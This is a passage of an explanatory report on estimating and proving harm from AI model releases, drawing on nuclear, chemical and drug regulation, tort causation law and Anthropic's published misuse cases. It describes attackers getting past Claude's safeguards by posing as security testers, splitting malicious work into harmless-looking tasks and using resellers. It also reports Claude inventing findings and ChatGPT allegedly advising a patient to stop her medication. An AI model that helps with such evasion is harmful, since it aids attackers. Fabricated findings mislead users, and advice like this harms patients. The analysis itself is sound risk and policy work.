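Attackers, unlike random equipment faults, can be timed to do the most damage. The NRC recognised this in its 1986 safety goals, which exclude sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk. For security, it instead describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their numbers, training, weapons and possible help from insiders. Mock attackers then test the defences at least every three years. AI developers could similarly write detailed attacker profiles and repeatedly try to defeat their own safeguards. They could then state that a release can withstand a specified attacker, but they would not have a yearly probability of harm.

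Access to an AI model also has no dose-response curve, because harm doesn't rise steadily with the number of users. The closest equivalent to a dose is the computing budget or the number of attempts. For hacking, evaluators could measure success at several budgets and plot a curve, but for biological weapons, extra hours with a model may not much help someone who has no laboratory.

Chemical regulators can study a hazard for decades because the chemical stays the same. Experts suspected a link between benzene and leukaemia in 1928, but OSHA's research arm didn't call the proof conclusive until 1976. AI models can change faster than anyone can study them. AI regulators could require a new analysis after each significant change, as the NRC does, but they would need much faster tests.

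The lack of a record of past catastrophes matters most for biology. Regulators of benzene had leukaemia cases, and aviation's limit of one in a billion rests on decades of crashes. AI-assisted epidemics have no such record, so there would be almost no evidence to support a limit of one in a million. Cybercrime does have a record of incidents, costs and repeat offenders, so a reactor-style calculation is at least conceivable for ordinary ransomware. For biological weapons, the more realistic models are Ethyl, which involved a reasoned finding from incomplete evidence, and drug scheduling, which compares a substance with one already known to be dangerous.

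The table applies each standard to the release of an AI model.

| Standard | Who would have to prove it | Evidence that would meet it | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification, as at IARC | The body that classifies the model | Reproducible results showing a dangerous capability | Proof that test scores predict success in real attacks |
| Four-step assessment | The developer or an agency, depending on the law | Uplift for each type of actor at different levels of access, combined with exposure in this release | A dose-response curve and the number of would-be attackers |
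| Benzene | The regulator | Evidence that this release more likely than not poses a significant risk, which a restriction would reduce | An agreed meaning of "significant", and uplift results for current models |
| Ethyl | The regulator | A reasoned finding, from incomplete evidence, of significant risk to identifiable people | A reasoned link from the capability to those people, taking account of this release's safeguards |
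| Endangerment and contribution | The regulator | One finding that AI-assisted attacks endanger the public, and another that this release contributes | A shared estimate of the total risk, and a rule for how small a contribution may be ignored |
| Abuse potential | The developer supplies studies and the regulator decides | A comparison with a model or other aid known to help attackers, plus reports of actual misuse | Positive controls, and a shared system for collecting reports of misuse |
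| Reactors and aircraft | The developer | A calculated frequency of disaster below a set limit, with no single failure able to cause one | Failure data, an agreed limit, and a way to include attackers who adapt |

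## Tracing harm to a particular product after release

Once a model is in use, investigators can look for harm that has happened. Suppose a gang breaks into a hospital, and police find its conversations with an AI model on a seized laptop. The conversations show that the gang used the model, but not whether the gang would have failed without it, which a court would usually need to know to decide whether the developer is liable.

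### What developers can observe

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of misuse that it found by monitoring its own service.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

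Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The safeguards only partly stopped this work, although Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* suggests that they stopped it entirely.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked requests for help with a grant application |
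| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on venoms | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins | Largely let the work proceed |

Anthropic says it designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so it did not expect the filter to stop the work on venoms and toxins. The company banned accounts in these cases but does not claim that the scientists meant harm or that an attack is imminent.

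Both accounts are useful evidence about exposure because they show that determined users can get around regional restrictions through resellers, and that one banned operator was back within days. They also show which safeguards hold. In a separate 2026 case, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. An evaluator who tested only the openly malicious requests would have underestimated how much help the developer could get.

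### Would it have happened anyway?

Neither account compares what the users did with what they would have done without Claude. The espionage group was well funded and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. It might have hired more people or used another company's model. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. Without Claude, the attack would probably have been slower or had fewer targets, but the account gives no figures for the group's earlier operations.

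The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to its effect, because the same harm might have been done by other means. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. AI agents did nearly all of the work, but the collective was already known for large data thefts, so some of this harm might have happened without AI.

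In the chikungunya case, there is direct evidence that other models substituted for Claude. The researchers reached Claude through an unauthorised platform, whose developer redirected requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. Blocking those requests reduced exposure to Claude, but may have done little to reduce the help the researchers received. The bird flu case suggests that blocking can reduce that help, because the filters left that researcher with weaker models. Anthropic's own estimate, based on the conversations, is that these models helped much less than its best ones would have.

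### Missing denominators

Drug regulators have long had to interpret reports of this kind. After a medicine goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of suspected side effects. Suppose the agency receives 50 reports of liver failure. The reporting rate is ten times higher if 100,000 people took the drug than if a million did. Some patients would have developed liver failure without the drug, and many cases never reach the agency. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

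Regulators can still use the reports to find warning signs. If 2% of the reports about one drug concern liver failure, compared with 0.5% for other drugs, the fourfold difference is a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk, because publicity or a group of worried doctors can also raise the share of liver failure reports. To estimate the risk, researchers use medical records or insurance claims, which also cover patients who took the drug and stayed well.

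AI developers know how many accounts and requests they have, but seldom learn what users do afterwards. Police and hospitals know about attacks, but often not which model the attacker used. Anthropic came closest to establishing a total against which misuse could be compared when it examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count excludes anyone whose connection to such an institution Anthropic missed. The published cases are also the most notable ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

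A year without any detected misuse is hard to interpret for the same reason. If monitoring catches one case in ten, there is a 5% chance of detecting none even when 30 cases are expected that year.

### General and specific causation

American courts have dealt with similar gaps in lawsuits over chemicals and drugs. They distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause a type of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's harm), and a plaintiff normally has to prove both. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, explains that epidemiology mainly addresses general causation.

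In the hospital example, general causation means that a model's help can turn a failed break-in into a successful one. A capability evaluation makes this plausible, and a well-run uplift study could show it directly. Specific causation means that the model made the difference in this gang's break-in, which neither test can establish on its own.

In 1965, Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. The last column applies them to break-ins.

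| Viewpoint | What to ask | Evidence about AI and break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Whether gangs with the model succeed ten times as often or only slightly more often |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Agreement between trials, police records and insurers' data |
| Specificity | Does it concern a particular harm and group? | A rise only in the kinds of attack the model helps with |
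| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Use of the model before the break-in, not just to sort the stolen files |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Success rising with the number of attempts or the computing budget |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Logs in which the model finds the flaw that the gang used |
| Coherence | Does the explanation fit other known facts? | A match with what police know about how gangs work |
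| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Fewer break-ins after the developer closes accounts |
| Analogy | Have similar things caused similar harm? | The effect of earlier automated hacking tools |

Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints could provide indisputable evidence for or against causation, and he did not intend them as a checklist or scoring system. Most epidemiologists now insist, however, that a cause has to come before its effect.

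The logs of the espionage campaign are strong evidence on temporality and plausibility, because Anthropic could follow the AI as it found and exploited weaknesses. They provide little evidence on strength or consistency, which require a comparison group. Banning the users might serve as an experiment, but not if they return within days or switch to another model.

### From a risk ratio to a probability

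A risk ratio from a group can give an estimate of the chance that a model caused a particular harm. Suppose 1,000 attempts with a model produce 150 break-ins, and 1,000 comparable attempts without it produce 50. The model accounts for 100 extra break-ins. If nothing distinguishes one of the 150 from the rest, the chance that it was among the extra 100 is 100 ÷ 150, or 67%.

In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the probability of causation is

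(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

where RR = p₁ ÷ p₀. A risk ratio of 2 gives exactly 50%, and anything higher gives more. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, so a ratio above 2 became a rule of thumb for specific causation.

According to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, defence lawyers quickly adopted this argument after the judges' manual appeared to endorse it in 1994. They can use it to argue that a study showing a risk ratio of 1.5 counts against the plaintiff, even though the study suggests that the product causes harm. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. It held that plaintiffs relying on statistical evidence alone would have to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Evidence about the individual can change the conclusion. If a gang had failed for a year and then succeeded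 an hour after consulting the model, the case for causation would be stronger than the group average suggests.

The table applies the formula to the estimate that Hong made for a typical task after the Active Site laboratory trial, and to the limits of its 95% credible interval.

| Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | No positive probability |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 30% |
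| 2.62 (upper limit) | 62% |

If a participant with access to the models completed such a task, the best estimate is a 30% chance that they would have failed without the models. That is below the "more likely than not" standard, although the interval includes values that would meet it. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 13% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2, which the standard requires.

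These percentages apply to success in the laboratory, not to the probability that AI caused a biological attack, and a model might affect the other steps of an attack differently. If a model raised the number of attempts by 50% and also multiplied success by 1.42, the ratio for completed attacks would be 1.5 × 1.42 = 2.13, and the probability of causation would rise to 53%.

The trial also couldn't trace success to a particular product. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so even a ratio of 10 would not show which company's model was responsible.

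### Why the formula can be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the formula counts only extra cases, although an exposure can also contribute to cases that would have happened eventually. Suppose 20 gangs would each have broken into a hospital in December, but a model lets them do it in March. The total for the year is 20 either way, so the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero. But the model contributed to all 20 break-ins, and the patients lost their privacy nine months sooner.

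The judges' manual makes a related point about exposures that bring a disease on earlier. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes it, arguing that researchers can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods. In the hospital example, a count for January to June would show 20 break-ins with the model and none without it. But researchers couldn't tell from that count whether a gang would have attacked later without the model or not at all.

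The formula's estimate can also be too low when a product prevents some cases while causing others. Suppose 50 in 1,000 attempts succeed without a model and 71 succeed with it, a ratio of 1.42. By the formula, the model caused 21 of the 71 successes, or 30%. But if the model's bad advice also ruined 20 of the 50 attempts that would have succeeded without it, only 30 of those remain, so the model must have enabled the other 41. The true share is 41 ÷ 71, or 58%. Comparing only the totals in a trial can't distinguish these two situations, and models did give bad advice in the Active Site trial.

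If a study is free of bias, the formula gives a minimum for the probability of causation. A ratio well above 2 is therefore good evidence for a plaintiff, but a ratio below 2 does not show that the product probably made no difference.

### Other ways to decide

Some courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California judges typically tell juries that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The test helps when two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Otherwise, each person who started a fire could escape liability by arguing that the house would have burned anyway.

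The substantial-factor test would help a hospital whose attackers used two AI models when either would have been enough for the attack. It might not help if the attackers could have succeeded without any model, because California's standard jury instructions generally don't count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Many workers with asbestos-related cancer had inhaled fibres from several manufacturers, and nobody could tell which fibres had started the tumour. In 1997 California's supreme court relaxed the causation requirement for these workers, letting them show instead that a product had contributed substantially to their risk of cancer. Victims of an attack that drew on several AI models could ask for similar treatment, but a court would have to decide whether help from different models adds up the way inhaled fibres do.

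The same court had gone further in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken DES, a hormone drug that many companies sold in the same form. Since the women often couldn't identify the manufacturer, the court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. That approach fits AI models poorly, because a company with 40% of users and good safeguards might supply hardly any dangerous help, while one with 1% might supply most of it.

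The United States uses a much more generous rule for nuclear weapons workers who develop cancer. Under a law passed in 2000, government scientists estimate a worker's radiation dose and calculate the probability that radiation caused the cancer, along with its uncertainty. The worker qualifies for compensation if the upper 99% credibility limit of that probability is at least 50%, so the best estimate can be far below 50%. Some workers qualify without a calculation if scientists cannot reconstruct their dose and they have one of the listed cancers.

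By this standard, the Active Site figure would pass. The probability is 62% at the upper end of the 95% interval, and the 99% limit is higher. But greater uncertainty makes it easier to qualify under this rule, so a small, badly run study of a harmless model could pass if it produced a wide enough interval. The rule makes sense for compensating people whom the government exposed to radiation, often with incomplete records, but it would be a poor way to decide which AI release had raised the risk.

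### What courts have decided about AI

By late November 2026, no court appeared to have published a decision that weighed the evidence and ruled on whether a chatbot caused a death or an attack. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that the chatbot company Character.AI and its partner Google settled two suits over teenagers' suicides without admitting liability, so neither case produced a ruling on causation.

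Many more are pending. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five private complaints in a single week of October. John Wihbey, a media professor at Northeastern University, doubts that they will transform the industry as the tobacco cases did. He said of the causal link between a technology and one person's harm, "It is not that easy to prove that", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*

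The suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University come closest to the misuse that capability evaluations are meant to anticipate. Victims' families and survivors allege that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that the company asked a federal court in November to dismiss the amended suits. A ruling on that request would decide whether the claims are legally sound, but not whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

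OpenAI also disputes causation when the person harmed was the user. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI responded that, to the extent anything caused his death, his misuse of ChatGPT contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

A suit filed in October 2026 shows that a plaintiff may have to prove more than one causal link. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes the death of Bowen Wan, who had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade. Her parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then gave her a plan to stop her medication within about 25 days. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. To establish causation, her parents would have to prove that the chatbot's answers led to her decision to stop the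 medication and that this decision led to her death. She already worried that the drug was affecting her in job interviews, so OpenAI could argue that she might have stopped taking it without the chatbot.

Suppose a patient stops taking a medicine after talking to a chatbot, and then dies. If stopping multiplies the risk of death by five, the probability that it caused the death is 80%. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that the patient would have kept taking the medicine without the chatbot. If the two are independent, the probability that the chatbot caused the death is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which is below half even though each step is more likely than not. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and a jury that considered the steps one at a time might well find for the plaintiff.

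Product cases also often compare a product with a safer version of it, rather than with no product at all. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Wan family's lawyers point to OpenAI's rules for its models, which don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The lawyers argue that advice on prescription drugs should have had an equally firm limit, so their baseline is ChatGPT with that limit. For a hacking model, the baseline would be the same release with a better filter, and a plaintiff would need evidence that the filter would have stopped the attacker.

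Courts have found causation in cases about related technologies. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the driver two-thirds. These shares divide blame between parties who both contributed to the crash, so Tesla's share is not a one-in-three probability of causation.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had caused a young woman's mental health problems. *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) links the verdict to the pending chatbot suits. The judge upheld it in June, citing substantial evidence that she "was harmed by the design features of Instagram" (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta said it expected to win on appeal. The verdict shows that a jury can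 connect a digital product's design to one person's harm without a controlled trial of that person. It does not settle the harder case of a model that helps one person attack another.

### Revising the estimate made before release

Evidence gathered after release is most useful when analysts apply it to the part of the risk estimate it concerns. A successful jailbreak or a reseller network is evidence about exposure, while a user switching to a rival product after a refusal is evidence about the comparison with alternatives. An incident with no outside attacker, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, may reveal a pathway that the original estimate left out.

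The earlier safety case can show how to revise exposure. The developer wanted to keep added damage below $1 million a year, which required safeguards that let no more than 3.3% of attempts use the dangerous capability. Suppose its tests suggested 2%, and it trusted them about as much as it would trust seeing one such case in 50 attempts. After launch, police examine 40 attempted break-ins and find that six used the capability. Combining the two gives

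(1 + 6) ÷ (50 + 40) ≈ 7.8%

The added damage is then $30 million × 0.078, or about $2.3 million a year, and the developer should tighten access. The developer also has to check how the police chose the 40 attempts, because if the police mostly catch careless gangs, and careful gangs are better at getting past safeguards, even 7.8% may be too low.

A staged launch can provide the comparison needed to revise the risk ratio. Suppose a model launches in one group of countries a year before it launches in a second group. Over that year, break-ins rise from 10,000 to 13,000 in the first group and from 10,000 to 12,000 in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the release caused about 1,000 of the first group's 3,000 additional break-ins. If the counts were in the hundreds, chance variation would hide a proportionally similar effect. Resellers would also make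 the comparison less accurate by giving people in the second group early access, as they gave access to users in regions Anthropic doesn't serve.

The same figures can help show whether the release caused a particular break-in (specific causation). The release accounts for 1,000 of the 13,000 break-ins in the first group of countries, or about 8%. If investigators find that attackers used the model in 2,600 of the 13,000, including all 1,000 caused by the release, then the release accounts for 38% of the break-ins involving the model. A hospital that can prove its attackers used the model therefore has a much stronger claim than one that can't, but without further evidence, the probability that the release caused its break-in is still below 50%.

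A developer can respond to a revised risk estimate by tightening filters or withdrawing access, but if it has published the weights, it can use what it learns only to make its next release safer.
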